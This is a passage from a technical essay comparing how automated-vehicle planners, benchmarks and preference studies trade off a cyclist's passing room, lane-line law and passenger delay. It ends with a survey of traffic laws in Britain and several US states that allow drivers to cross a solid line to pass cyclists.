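Under strict ranking, a tiny difference on a high rule outweighs any difference on a low one. Rulebooks can reduce this problem through how they measure violations. In the test with the stationary vehicle, the clearance violation is max(0, C − gap), where C is a chosen threshold, so all gaps of C or more tie at zero and the next rule decides. With C at 1.5 m on the 7 m road, a vehicle that overtakes with clearance ranked first leaves exactly 1.5 m and crosses the line by one metre. Without the threshold, it would drive along the far edge of the road. The choice of C therefore matters as much as the choice of a weight, but C is a distance, which a cyclist can understand more easily.

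A ranking can also put the wrong rule first. In one experiment, two vehicles appear about 12 m ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane. At the permitted braking rate, the car needs almost 13 m to stop. If the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more distance to brake and hits more slowly. If avoiding collisions for which the car is at fault ranks above avoiding others, it stays in its lane and hits harder. Predictability is one reason to want the car to stay in its lane, but the ranking also suits a manufacturer that would have to pay for the collision in the opposite lane and not for the one in the car's own lane.

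*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) turns rulebooks into a control method. Any two rules must be either ranked one above the other or treated as equal. The controller first tries to satisfy every rule. If it can't, it relaxes the lowest-ranked group, then the next, while keeping violations as small as it can. The method can also grade driving afterwards, failing a trajectory if the controller can find another that violates the ranked rules less. A close pass would therefore fail if the vehicle could have stayed behind and doing so would have violated the ranked rules less.

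### Imitating ranks with very unequal weights

No fixed set of weights reproduces a strict ranking of graded violations in general, but weights that are far enough apart may come close. Hajieghrary and colleagues, who work at the lorry-automation company Torc Robotics, tested this with a controller called W-SQP. It sorts nine families of driving rules into four tiers and multiplies the squared violations in each by a penalty:

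| Tier | Examples | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Collisions, road edge | 100,000,000 |
| Regulation | Speed limit, traffic lights, route | 100,000 |
| Comfort | Hard braking, jerk | 100 |
| Efficiency | Distance to nearby vehicles | 1 |

The second cyclist in the earlier example rides out of a driveway and leaves the vehicle a metre short of room. With squared penalties in the ratio 3 to 1, the vehicle took a quarter of that metre from the cyclist's gap. If the gap were in the safety tier and the line in the regulation tier, the ratio would be 1,000 to 1 and the vehicle would take about a millimetre from the gap.

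Hajieghrary and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as a bias towards priority, not a guarantee, because a large enough gain in a lower tier can still outweigh a loss in a higher one. With these squared penalties, a safety violation of 0.01 is penalised no more than a regulatory violation of about 0.32. Units differ even within the safety tier, which measures collisions in square metres and road-edge violations in metres. The constraints also simplify the rules. The collision constraint requires 3 m between the centre of the vehicle and the centre of any object, whether a cyclist or a lorry.

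The trial used 150 scenes of recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with a preference for complicated ones. The controller replanned ten times a second. Its median solving time was 28 milliseconds, but without a time limit the slowest solution took 5.74 seconds. A limit of 90 milliseconds cut the maximum to 104 milliseconds but stopped 12 percent of the calculations before they had finished.

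The baseline was expert replay, in which the simulated car repeats what the recorded human driver did. On 16 safety and regulatory rules, W-SQP's average compliance was 0.04 percentage points lower than the human's, with a 95 percent interval from 1.07 points lower to 0.52 higher. Two simpler planners did about 2 points worse than the human. W-SQP's compliance fell further on some rules, by 2.9 points for keeping off surfaces that vehicles can't drive on, 2.3 for the speed limit, 2.1 for staying on the drivable road and 1.0 for keeping out of bicycle lanes. The three largest losses occurred in the half of the scenes where the vehicle strayed furthest from the human's path, and disappeared in the other half. Two of the three concern the edge of the road, which is in the top tier, so even the largest penalty did not prevent these losses.

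The trial gives limited evidence about cyclists' safety. The vehicle complied with the passing-distance rule 98.9 percent of the time, against 99.3 percent for the human driver, a difference that could be due to chance. But the measure counts every moment without a cyclist as compliant. If a cyclist were nearby for 5 percent of the time and the vehicle were too close for half of that, it would still score 97.5 percent. The trial also doesn't test the conflict between staying behind a solid line and giving a cyclist enough room, because none of the 25 rules in the full evaluation forbids crossing a solid line.

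There is stronger evidence that the order of the tiers matters. When Hajieghrary and colleagues gave all four tiers the same penalty of 10,000, the average loss on the 16 rules grew from 0.04 to 0.91 points. Raising every penalty to 100,000,000 increased the loss to 1.03, so higher penalties didn't help when the tiers were unranked. They also report that the controller broke its route constraint in about 17 percent of steps and its speed constraint in 1.6 percent, and take this as a sign that the controller shifts violations to lower priorities. That inference is doubtful, because the controller puts the route and the speed limit in the same tier.

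Solving the ranks one after another provides the missing guarantee only if the solver finds the true best solution at each rank, which is hard to ensure when trajectories have to go round obstacles. Penlington and colleagues compared this approach with their own method, which shrinks the lower weights during the search, also on 150 Waymo scenes. The two tied in 117. In two others, the rank-by-rank solver found a poor solution at one level that the lower levels could not undo, and the car left the road and stopped. In a constructed scene where a car cuts in and brakes, Penlington and colleagues' method found the better-ranked manoeuvre in 13 of 15 variants, but in one of the other two, the car that cut in pushed the automated vehicle onto the hard shoulder.

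### Pass-or-fail terms in benchmark scores

Benchmarks for planners often mix ranking and weighing in a single formula. nuPlan, a widely used one, and the later NAVSIM both multiply pass-or-fail terms by a weighted average:

score = gate 1 × gate 2 × … × weighted average

One of the planners that Hajieghrary and colleagues used for comparison chooses its trajectories with a nuPlan-style score. A trajectory scores zero if it fails a pass/fail check for collisions or for leaving the road. Otherwise, its score is an average of progress along the route, comfort and compliance with the speed limit.

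Suppose that following the cyclist scores 0.2 for progress and 1 for comfort and speed, while passing scores 1 on all three. With equal weights, following averages 0.73 and passing averages 1, so the vehicle passes if the score has no gate for solid lines. A gate that sets the score for crossing the line to zero makes the vehicle follow. A softer gate that halves the score gives passing 0.5, and the vehicle still follows. But if progress had 80 percent of the weight, following would drop to 0.36 and the vehicle would cross the line. Other terms can therefore outweigh a partial gate, as they can the flat penalty in the opening example.

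Full gates, which set an option's score to zero if it fails, work like top-ranked rules as long as at least one option passes them all. If every option fails a gate, they all score zero, so a light collision scores the same as a fatal one. Rulebooks measure this case most carefully.

Some evaluations also reward a planner for driving like the recorded human. W-SQP lost 10.1 points on the two rules that do this, on which the human can't lose any. In the incident that the Delft simulation is based on, the human driver overtook illegally, so a vehicle would lose points under such a rule for staying behind the cyclist. Hajieghrary and colleagues note that nuPlan's main score for simulated driving excludes such measures.

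### A cost for sharing out risk

Rulebooks and benchmark scores aim to prevent collisions but mostly don't specify who should bear the risk of one. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) made the distribution of risk part of the objective. For each candidate trajectory, the planner calculates each road user's risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1.

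The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where others will go. The harm estimate comes from American crash records and depends on how much a person's speed changes, which depends on the masses. If a 1,500 kg car at 30 km/h hits the back of a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle and is riding at 5 km/h, the cyclist's speed changes by 23.6 km/h and the car's by 1.4 km/h. The model distinguishes people with a vehicle body around them from people without one, and ignores age, sex and other personal characteristics. Each person's risk for the whole trajectory is its highest value at any moment. A ten-second pass beside a cyclist therefore counts the same as a two-second pass if the worst moment is equally risky.

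The planner first rules out trajectories that exceed a maximum acceptable risk. Geisslinger and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that stays behind cyclists because overtaking would be too risky. Among the remaining trajectories, the planner minimises the sum of a risk cost, a comfort cost and a mobility cost. If every trajectory exceeds the limit, it chooses the one with the lowest risk cost. The arguments about constraints supported a similar combination of a limit on risk and a penalty for any risk below it.

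The risk cost is

J = wB·JB + wE·JE + wM·JM − wB·JR

| Term | Principle | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| JB | Lowest overall risk (Bayes) | Average risk of all road users |
| JE | Equality | Average difference in risk between pairs of road users |
| JM | Priority for the worst-off (maximin) | Greatest possible harm, raised to a power γ of at least 1 |
| JR | Responsibility | Sum of each person's risk times their share of responsibility |

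The last term gives less weight to risks faced by people who create the danger themselves. It assigns a share of responsibility between 0 and 1 to anyone who breaks a traffic rule, to drivers who could have avoided running into the vehicle ahead, and to motor vehicles in proportion to the danger their mass brings to the road. One purpose is to discourage pedestrians from stepping into the road because they know the vehicle will stop. Geisslinger and colleagues accept that software can't tell a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger.

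They say that using wB for this term ensures that the planner never tries to raise a responsible person's risk for no benefit. The printed formula doesn't achieve that, because JB divides by the number of road users and JR does not. With four road users, the risk to a person whose share of responsibility is 0.3 gets a weight of 0.25 − 0.3 = −0.05, so these two terms together reward raising that person's risk. Dividing JR by the same number would fix this.

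The tests compared three planners in 2,000 simulated scenes: the ethical planner with equal weights, a selfish one that minimised only its own vehicle's risk, and a standard one that ignored risk. Across the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical planner exposed its own vehicle to about the same risk as the selfish planner did, and exposed others, especially cyclists and pedestrians, to much less. Vulnerable road users still faced the most risk, because a collision harms them more. The benefit was less clear in the simulated accidents, where total harm to people outside the vehicle was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of accidents.

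### When the principles disagree

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised this cost function in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, they argued that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles can directly conflict.

Maximin is the principle most open to the first complaint. Rawls proposed it for the basic institutions of a society, which shape whole lives. The planner instead applies it to the worst injury that a single manoeuvre could cause, however unlikely. If a collision would be equally severe in a close pass and a wide one, the maximin cost JM is the same for both, even though a collision is far less likely in the wide pass.

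Opposition between the principles is easy to produce. With invented risks in millionths:

| Option | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average | Difference | Greatest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Pass wider, beside a ditch | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Follow very closely | 0 | 7 | 3.5 | 7 | 0.1 |

Choosing the lowest average leads to the first pass, equality to the pass beside the ditch, and maximin to following closely, where a collision is likely but gentle. Geisslinger and colleagues could reply that they combine the principles for this reason. They argue that no single principle is enough, and the purpose of a weighted sum is to resolve conflicts between its terms.

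That reply works only if the terms belong in the same sum, and including the equality term can make the planner favour a change that harms one person and helps nobody. Suppose the vehicle makes the first pass nearer the ditch without giving the cyclist any more room, which raises the passenger's risk from 1 to 5 and leaves the cyclist's at 5. The average rises from 3 to 5 and the difference falls from 4 to 0. With equal weights, their sum falls from 7 to 5, so the planner counts the change as an improvement. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection to equality. It arises for any number of road users whenever wE is more than half of wB, and the published tests used equal weights. Positive weights guarantee a choice that is Pareto-optimal for the terms in the sum, but not necessarily for the people, because the difference between two people's risks is not itself a harm to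 either of them.

The weights aren't equal in effect either. The average and the difference are a few millionths in this example, while the greatest harm is 0.5 or 0.1, so the maximin term determines nearly all of the result unless γ is large. At γ = 1, the gap between the two harms is 0.4, at least 400,000 times the gaps in average risk. At γ = 20, a harm of 0.5 shrinks to roughly one millionth and the terms become comparable. Geisslinger and colleagues introduced γ because the maximin term ignores probability, but they don't fix its value, and they leave the weights and the maximum acceptable risk to a future social consensus. Their critics Paulo and Kirchmair hold a similar view on that last point. Hölzer (2025) reports in *Enter Technico*, a review of a later book by the two, that they think the public has to decide such dilemmas.

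### Risk from another road user's position

Tolksdorf and colleagues make a different criticism, that Geisslinger's planner estimates everyone's risk from the vehicle's information. A cyclist can't see a car coming up behind, so the cyclist has less information about the car's next movement than the car has about the cyclist's. A collision also harms the two unequally. Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore calculate two risks for each pairing of the vehicle with another road user, the vehicle's risk from the road user and the road user's risk from the vehicle. Their egoistic cost averages the vehicle's risks, their altruistic cost averages the other road users' risks, and their collective cost is the mean of those two costs.

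The tests covered 683 scenes, of which 547 were T-junctions, 71 were merges and 65 were recorded on an American highway. Each scene ran once with the egoistic cost and three times each with the collective and altruistic costs, at low, moderate and high uncertainty about what the vehicle would do next. Compared with the egoistic cost, the collective cost lowered the risk cost of each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 percent and raised the vehicle's own risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7 percent. It hardly reduced progress, and at the T-junctions the vehicle covered about 52 m on average with either cost. The purely altruistic cost did worst overall because it exposed the vehicle to a lot of risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective cost did.

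The comparison somewhat favours the collective cost, since a planner should do well when judged by the quantity it minimises. The planner also estimates the other road users' risk itself. Models of what others expect a vehicle to do are at an early stage, so Tolksdorf and colleagues set the uncertainty by hand, with the same factor for everyone in a scene. The objective would therefore include only the manufacturer's assumption about a cyclist's uncertainty over what the vehicle will do.

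Still, the idea is needed in the cyclist case. A planner that uses only its own precise knowledge of the vehicle's path can rate a fast pass at half a metre as safe, even though the cyclist doesn't know that the vehicle will hold its line. In the simulation, high uncertainty made the vehicle wait and merge behind a second car, while low uncertainty made it accelerate into a narrow gap ahead of that car. By the same logic, though, a cyclist on the rural road who looks over a shoulder and sees the vehicle would count as less uncertain, and might get less room than one who hasn't noticed it.

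Neither planner fully covers the three interests in the cyclist case. The cost function of Geisslinger and colleagues has no term for crossing a line, so it accounts for the law mainly through other people's violations. Tolksdorf and colleagues penalize crossing lane markings but allow it, and they set no maximum risk. Both planners add the passenger's progress and other people's safety into one sum, although Geisslinger and colleagues limit how far one can be traded for the other.

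### Traffic that does not react

In both groups' simulations, other road users follow fixed paths whatever the vehicle does. Every planner therefore meets the same traffic, which makes the planners easier to compare but distorts the risks. At a T-junction, the egoistic vehicle turned in front of an approaching car. A real driver would probably have braked, reducing the chance of a collision, but would have been frightened and delayed, which the simulation doesn't record. It also can't show a cyclist wobbling when a car comes close, or a driver losing patience behind a waiting vehicle and overtaking it and the cyclist together. A planner could therefore appear to reduce the risk to others in such a test and still make the road more dangerous.

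Geisslinger and colleagues left the responsibility term out of their tests because the people in those tests never change their behaviour. The term is meant to influence how people act around automated vehicles, for example by discouraging them from stepping into the road.

The simulated cars in the W-SQP trial reacted to traffic only by adjusting their speed to the car in front, using a standard formula. The human benchmark was a replayed recording, so it could not respond to the simulated cars around it. W-SQP did 2.6 percentage points better than the human on following distance, but Hajieghrary and colleagues concede that part of this gain may arise because the replayed car could not slow down.

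## What experts, crowds and drivers prefer

Designers chose the weights, priorities and limits in all these planners. Other researchers have tried to learn such values from people, either by asking which manoeuvre they prefer or by inferring drivers' priorities from their behaviour.

### Experts on the cyclist case

Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 experts, 12 from academia and six from industry. They recruited the experts through their own professional networks and referrals, and about half of the 35 people they contacted took part. The experts watched a short video of the cyclist case, with no safe passing zone in sight.

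The experts treated only safety as non-negotiable. Those who accepted overtaking set conditions, such as a clear opposite lane or enough room for the cyclist. The experts treated traffic law as a conditional obligation, and many thought crossing the line could be justified if it made traffic safer or smoother. Only one expert, the only one with a background in the law on automated vehicles, said the vehicle should stay behind the cyclist.

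The main questions asked what everyone on the road would do next and why, so many of the answers were predictions, and the other 17 experts did not necessarily recommend overtaking. The article cites six experts for the view that the vehicle should overtake. Five predicted that the human driver would take over and pass the cyclist. If they are right, programming a vehicle to obey the line may not keep it behind the cyclist, at least while a person can take control.

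The experts' general principles did not reliably predict their verdicts. Suryana and colleagues name four experts who described following the rules as a strict moral baseline, yet two of them also argued that the vehicle should cross this double line. One worried about the risk and frustration that a slow vehicle causes, and the other about the discomfort of the cyclist and the passenger.

The researchers' conclusions also changed between versions. In a 2025 preprint, Suryana and colleagues recommended that vehicles favour pragmatic action where strict compliance interferes with comfort, efficiency or environmental quality, provided that safety is "fully maintained". In the published version, which adds the results of a ranking task, they conclude that departures from the rules should serve the public good and not just the occupants' convenience. The two versions draw on much the same interviews,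 but only the preprint lets the passenger's comfort alone justify crossing the line. The safety condition is also hard to apply because every pass carries some risk, and one expert remarked that a vehicle that put zero risk first might never move.

Most of the experts worked in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain, and the study did not recruit anyone as a cyclist or a road official. The questionnaire asked the experts to rank three manoeuvres: staying behind, passing within the lane, and passing in the opposite lane. It also asked them to imagine being each stakeholder in turn and to score, from 0 to 100, how far the vehicle considered that person's wishes at seven moments of a pass. These questions were more direct than the ones the researchers analysed, but the article does not report the answers. The scores would be a useful check on the Delft formulas.

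### From a ranking to a weight

In the ranking task, the experts put the wishes of three people in order of importance:

| Stakeholder | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Road policymaker | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Passenger | 0 | 7 | 10 |

The eighteenth expert refused to rank them, on the ground that legal and safety obligations should decide the matter and not preferences.

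The questionnaire's wording favoured the cyclist, because it described the cyclist as wanting a safe distance and the passenger as wanting to get to the office on time. An expert who ranked the cyclist first may have meant only that safety matters more than punctuality. Few people would disagree with that, and the ranking doesn't establish how many minutes of delay would justify reducing the gap to the cyclist by ten centimetres.

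A ranking also doesn't determine a set of weights. There are at least three plausible ways to use these answers in the four-option table from the opening example, and each leads to a different manoeuvre:

| Use of the ranking | Cyclist weight | Line weight | Delay weight | Manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three points for first place, two for second, one for third | 46 | 32 | 24 | Pass with a medium gap |
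| First places only | 12 | 5 | 0 | Follow |
| Strict priority in the majority's order | First | Second | Third | Pass wide |

The points totals are also nearly tied, at 322 for the medium pass, 326 for the wide pass and 330 for following. The experts agreed fairly well on the order, but their agreement does not determine what the vehicle should do.

### Drivers choosing between videos

Larger studies ask people to choose between whole trajectories, so each answer reflects how much of one goal they would give up for another. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) used 92 simulated traffic scenarios, each with several ways for an automated vehicle to drive through it. They showed 65 people pairs of videos and asked which showed the more reasonable driving. The participants gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair. Each participant had to pass a test and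 have driven more than 20,000 miles in North America.

For 45 percent of the video pairs, more than nine out of ten participants chose the same video, but for 11 percent the split was 60 to 40 or closer.

To get a single verdict for each pair, Helou and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every trajectory a positive score s so that

probability of preferring x to y = s(x) / (s(x) + s(y))

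The trajectory with the higher score counts as the crowd's choice. The median participant agreed with these choices 84.1 percent of the time. Because each trajectory has just one score, the choices always form a consistent ranking. The scores would therefore not show a cycle in majority preferences, like the one among the policymaker, driver and cyclist in the earlier example.

One pair of videos resembles the choice between keeping to the line and keeping the gap. One video showed a serious breach of clearance from a vehicle on the right, and the other showed a minor breach of the rule to stay on the correct side of the road. All 14 participants who compared the two chose the same video, apparently the one with the slight crossing. Experts at Helou's company, Motional, had designed a rulebook without seeing the data. It ranks staying on the correct side of the road above clearance from other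 vehicles, so on those two rules alone it would make the opposite choice. Overall, the rulebook matched the crowd on 78.9 percent of the pairs it could compare.

The dataset has serious gaps when applied to cyclists. It contains no bicycles, and the other road users never react to the vehicle. Helou and colleagues note that people find it hard to judge speed and comfort from a simulation, and that some videos didn't clearly show whether a collision had occurred.

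### A fixed order and a weighted sum on the same choices

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) tested a different rulebook on these data. The rulebook ranks groups of driving rules in a fixed order: immediate safety, keeping to the proper part of the road, extra safety margins such as clearance, predictability, and precautions against foreseeable risks. Its results can be compared with those of a weighted sum, because Helou and colleagues had trained a logistic regression on the same choices. That model multiplies the difference between two trajectories on each rule by a learned weight and adds the products, so in effect it selects the trajectory with the lower weighted sum of violations.

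| Method | Crowd's choices matched |
|---|---|
| Motional rulebook, with a decision tree for pairs it can't rank | 78.4% ± 2.8 |
| Weighted sum (logistic regression) | 79.1% ± 2.5 |
| Fixed order of rule groups | 80.9% ± 1.8 |
| Fixed order with tuned thresholds | 81.8% ± 2.0 |
| Random forest | 82.3% ± 2.4 |
| Order tuned to each scenario | 85.1% to 86.0% |

A random forest combines many decision trees, so it can give a rule more importance in some situations than in others. It did slightly better than the fixed order, which did slightly better than the weighted sum, but these differences are within the margins of error. The data therefore don't show whether people rank the rules or weigh them. The fixed order has the advantage that its designers chose it without using the crowd's answers as training data.

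The data also cannot settle the priority that matters most when a vehicle is behind a cyclist. The Motional rulebook ranks clearance from pedestrians above staying on the correct side of the road, while Chang and colleagues rank them the other way round. If the vehicle is going to pass anyway, the Motional order favours a wide pass and Chang and colleagues' order a close one. The two rulebooks differ in other ways too, but they match the crowd's preferences about equally often, partly because few of the simulated trajectories came too close to a pedestrian.

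Chang and colleagues see the higher figures for orders tuned to each scenario as confirmation that people's priorities depend on the context, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. The tuning keeps immediate safety at the top and picks the best of the 24 possible orders of the other four groups, using only about 18 pairs per scenario. Picking the best order can't reduce the match with those pairs, and would usually improve it a little by chance. The whole gain of five percentage points is about 84 pairs, or slightly less than one per scenario, and Chang and colleagues don't describe testing the tuned orders on pairs that they had held back.

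In Chang and colleagues' main example, several pedestrians walk close to the vehicle, and the default order of priorities makes it swerve away to restore its clearance. Most participants preferred it to hold its course. Tuning produces this behaviour by ranking predictability above clearance. But Chang and colleagues also suggest that people may care who caused the breach, so a clearance rule that counted only the vehicle's own approach might produce the same behaviour without changing the priorities.

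The way the rules measure violations mattered about as much as the choice of method. When Chang and colleagues counted the vehicle as on the correct side whenever its centre was, the rulebook's preference changed for 69 pairs and its agreement with the crowd fell by two points.

They attribute much of the remaining disagreement to differences in human judgement, since even the median participant matched the crowd only 84 percent of the time. A model that predicts the crowd's verdict can still exceed 84 percent, just as the average of many guesses is often more accurate than most of the individual guesses.

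The test provides almost no evidence about passenger time. Chang and colleagues left out the progress and comfort rules because of the dataset's limitations, and argue that including them would not have made the results worse because these rules rank last. But that ranking is an assumption, and anyone who would accept a slight crossing to avoid a long delay disagrees with it. The test can't show how many such people there are because it doesn't measure delay.

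### Progress against lane keeping

*DriveCritic* (2025) collects human judgements on that trade-off. It starts from recordings of human drivers who lost points on the NAVSIM benchmark for leaving their lane or making slow progress. In some, a driver briefly leaves the lane to pass a stopped vehicle. In others, a driver holds back for a good reason, while a faster alternative scores higher but would be less safe or less courteous. People then choose between the recorded trajectory and an alternative. Both kinds of scene are relevant to the cyclist case, since crossing the line is preferable in the first and waiting in the second. A fixed formula can misjudge both, but these scenes can't show how often that happens, because the researchers picked ones where the score looked wrong.

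*DriveJudge* (2026) reuses this dataset after removing many pairs in which people had no clear preference. In one of its annotated examples, a vehicle edges across a double yellow line because a truck has stopped in front, and this is labelled reasonable. Removing ambiguous pairs makes sense for a benchmark, which needs right answers, but those pairs can be the most useful ones for learning a weight. If everybody prefers a ten-second wait to a dangerous pass, that puts only a very loose bound on the value of time, whereas an even split between waiting a minute and going half a metre over the line suggests a rate at which people would trade one for the other.

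*Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026) asked 21 people to compare pairs of trajectories in seven scenarios, mainly to check whether a script's rankings looked reasonable to them. The participants watched simplified videos from above, which gave them the same kind of information the script had. The videos showed how wide a gap was but couldn't convey what a close pass feels like to a cyclist.

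### What drivers' behaviour implies

People may drive differently from how they say they would in surveys. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2023), in *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving*, used drone recordings of real traffic to infer how drivers value safety and progress. They studied 1,667 decisions about turning at a busy intersection, 2,441 about entering a roundabout and 288 about waiting for a pedestrian at a crosswalk.

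Their method treats each encounter as a game, in which every combination of actions has a safety value and a progress value for the driver, each between −1 and 1. In their example, a driver wants to turn right while another car approaches and speeds up. Waiting has a safety value of 0.5 and a progress value of 0.1, and turning has values of −0.9 and 1. If the driver waits and is maximising a weighted sum, the safety weight w must satisfy

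0.5w + 0.1(1 − w) ≥ −0.9w + 1(1 − w)

which holds for any w of about 0.39 or more. If the driver turns, w is about 0.39 or less. A single decision therefore gives a range of weights and not a single value.

Under the alternative, a satisficing rule, the driver looks for an option that is safe enough and then considers progress. An option is scored by its safety value if that value is at or below a threshold γ, and by its progress value otherwise. In the example, a driver who waits could have any threshold from −0.9 up to 1. With a lower threshold, both options are safe enough and the driver turns, because turning makes more progress.

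A weighted sum could explain every decision in the data, but the method allowed different weights for each decision. The satisficing rule could explain between 57 and 100 percent of decisions, depending on the type of encounter and on how drivers were assumed to reason about each other. When the choice is between waiting and going, some weights will favor any option that is better on at least one criterion. The perfect fit is therefore limited evidence for weighted sums, since it shows only that no driver chose an option that was worse on both criteria.

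Sarkar and colleagues also found that the estimated weights cluster near the extremes, and concluded that drivers mostly attend to either safety or progress instead of mixing them. The thresholds clustered near zero and looked more stable. The method probably explains part of this contrast. When a range of weights fits a decision, the procedure picks the weight that gives the chosen action the highest value. With two concerns, that weight lies at one end of the range, so the driver who waits gets an extreme safety weight of 1. Where a range of thresholds fitted, Sarkar and colleagues plotted the midpoint, which gives the same driver a moderate threshold of 0.05.

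Sarkar and colleagues' comparison of speeds raises a harder problem for fixed weights. The estimated weights differed significantly between speed groups in 72 percent of comparisons, and the thresholds in 42 percent. Where there was a difference, faster drivers appeared to put less weight on safety. People in a hurry may care less about safety, or the safety values may be a poor measure of risk for someone already moving fast. Recordings can't show which explanation is right, and the researchers propose controlled experiments to follow up their results.

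The strongest part of the study is its test on new decisions. Sarkar and colleagues trained a model on 80 percent of the games to predict a driver's weight or threshold from the speed, the manoeuvre and the type of encounter, then used it to predict what drivers did in the rest. These predictions were better than those made by giving safety and progress equal weights everywhere. Weighted sums predicted better at intersections and roundabouts, and the satisficing rule did better in encounters with pedestrians at crosswalks. Assuming that drivers follow the rules of priority gave poor predictions.

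The crosswalk result fits the earlier argument for limiting the cyclist's risk, since a satisficing driver doesn't let a pedestrian's safety fall below the threshold to make more progress. But the result comes from the smallest of the three sets of encounters, and none of them involved overtaking a cyclist.

### Who should bear the risk

The drivers in those recordings chose how much risk to impose on others. In the German survey by Krügel and Uhl, people used an interactive picture of traffic situations to show how they wanted an automated vehicle to drive. They accepted some risk to themselves to benefit others, and their choices differed significantly from what collision avoidance alone would produce. A planner that only minimises the chance of a crash would therefore not drive as these people wanted.

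People may accept only limited risk for the sake of others. In an online experiment with 276 participants, *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* set the risk of injury to the driver and to the pedestrians at 10, 50 or 90 percent. People were more likely to make the utilitarian choice, the one meant to reduce total harm, when the driver's own risk was lower. Because the experiment used a crash dilemma, it is weak evidence about overtaking. It does suggest that people respond to the size of a risk as well as to who bears it, which a simple ranking of stakeholders, like the one in the Delft interviews, cannot show.

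### What preferences could justify

None of these studies has found a set of weights that stays the same across roads and speeds, but they haven't ruled one out. A weight can appear to shift because a formula measures risk or clearance poorly. To find out, researchers could vary the gap and the delay separately on several kinds of road, ask cyclists and passengers to compare the results, and find the point where each group is evenly divided. If that point still varied after the measures accounted for speed and visibility, a planner with fixed weights would misrepresent what people want.

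Stable weights would still need a justification. Helou and colleagues asked experienced drivers, and Sarkar and colleagues observed drivers, so a planner that learned from either group would reproduce drivers' perspective, including any habit of passing cyclists too closely. A larger sample of drivers would make the estimate more precise but no fairer to cyclists. Cyclists would also usually lose a vote on priorities. Approval also depends on who would use the vehicle. Bonnefon and colleagues found that participants approved of impartial vehicles more for others than for themselves.

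Preferences carry more weight when they concern burdens that people bear themselves. Cyclists know better than anyone else how unpleasant a half-metre gap is, and passengers know what ten minutes are worth to them. Surveys of each group could correct the cost formulas, and a survey of cyclists might have revealed the flaw in the Delft curve, which hardly distinguishes a 1 m gap from a 2 m gap. If passengers agree to take on a little risk so that a cyclist has more room, as Krügel and Uhl's participants did, that is also a good reason for the vehicle to drive that way. But drivers' willingness to endanger a cyclist to save time is not a good reason to do so, however many drivers share it.

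## What traffic law and cars in service show

Legislators have already settled part of the trade-off that surveys try to measure. In some places, traffic law lets a driver cross a solid line to pass a slow cyclist. An automated vehicle in this situation has to choose between obeying the law and saving its passenger time only where crossing the line is illegal.

### Where the law lets drivers cross the line

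In Britain, *The Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016* allow a driver to cross or straddle a solid line, if it is safe and necessary, to pass a pedal cycle moving at 10 mph (16 km/h) or less. They also allow this for passing stationary vehicles and slow horses, and for avoiding an accident. The Highway Code, the official guide for British road users, repeats the cyclist exception in its *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* and adds that the road must be clear.

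The cyclist in the opening example rides at 5 km/h, so the exception applies. A planner that treats the law as a hard constraint may therefore pass in Britain, but has to stay behind the cyclist where there is no exception. The exception also changes the result for a planner that uses weighted costs. An earlier calculation split the cost of crossing the line into 2 points for the breach and the rest for danger to oncoming traffic. In Britain the 2 points disappear, and the medium pass has a cost of 7, compared with 11 for following. If the vehicle can see far enough to know that the oncoming lane is empty, the danger disappears as well. The wide pass then has the lowest cost, 2, and the law no longer conflicts with the cyclist's wish for room.

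The 16 km/h limit is a rough judgement about delay. On a road with a 30 km/h limit, following a cyclist at 5 km/h adds a minute per 100 m, while following one at 16 km/h adds about 10 seconds. Legislators allowed crossing only for the long delay, regardless of how late the passenger is. A sharp limit is awkward for a planner, though, because a cyclist riding at 15 km/h may reach 18 km/h on a short descent while the vehicle is alongside. A cautious planner would therefore start a pass only when the cyclist is riding well below 16 km/h.

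Florida's exception, in the Florida Senate's *No-passing zones* (2024), applies whatever the bicycle's speed, but the driver must cross the centre "safely and briefly" and only as far as passing requires. Legislators added it in 2021. Before that, a reader's comment on FlBikeLaw's *No-Passing Zones* (2013) pointed out that drivers had to leave a cyclist 3 feet but, according to the state's driver handbook, could not cross a double line to do so. FlBikeLaw's *Passing a Bicyclist in a No-Passing Zone* (2012) reports that Kansas already had an exception.

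North Carolina has since allowed such passes when there is no oncoming traffic and the driver can see far enough, as the advocacy group BikeWalk NC (2015) explains in a note added to an older article. A South Dakota town ordinance in the online library of American Legal Publishing lets drivers cross the centre line partly. These rules would have different effects on the 7 m road:

| Place | Bicycles covered | Gap | Distance over the line |
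|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 10 mph or slower | 1.5 m (Highway Code advice) | 1.00 m |
| Florida | Any speed | 3 ft (0.91 m) | 0.41 m |
| North Carolina | Any speed | 4 ft (1.22 m), or a full lane change | 0.72 m, or 1.80 m |
| South Dakota town | Any speed | 3 ft where the limit is 35 mph or less | 0.41 m |

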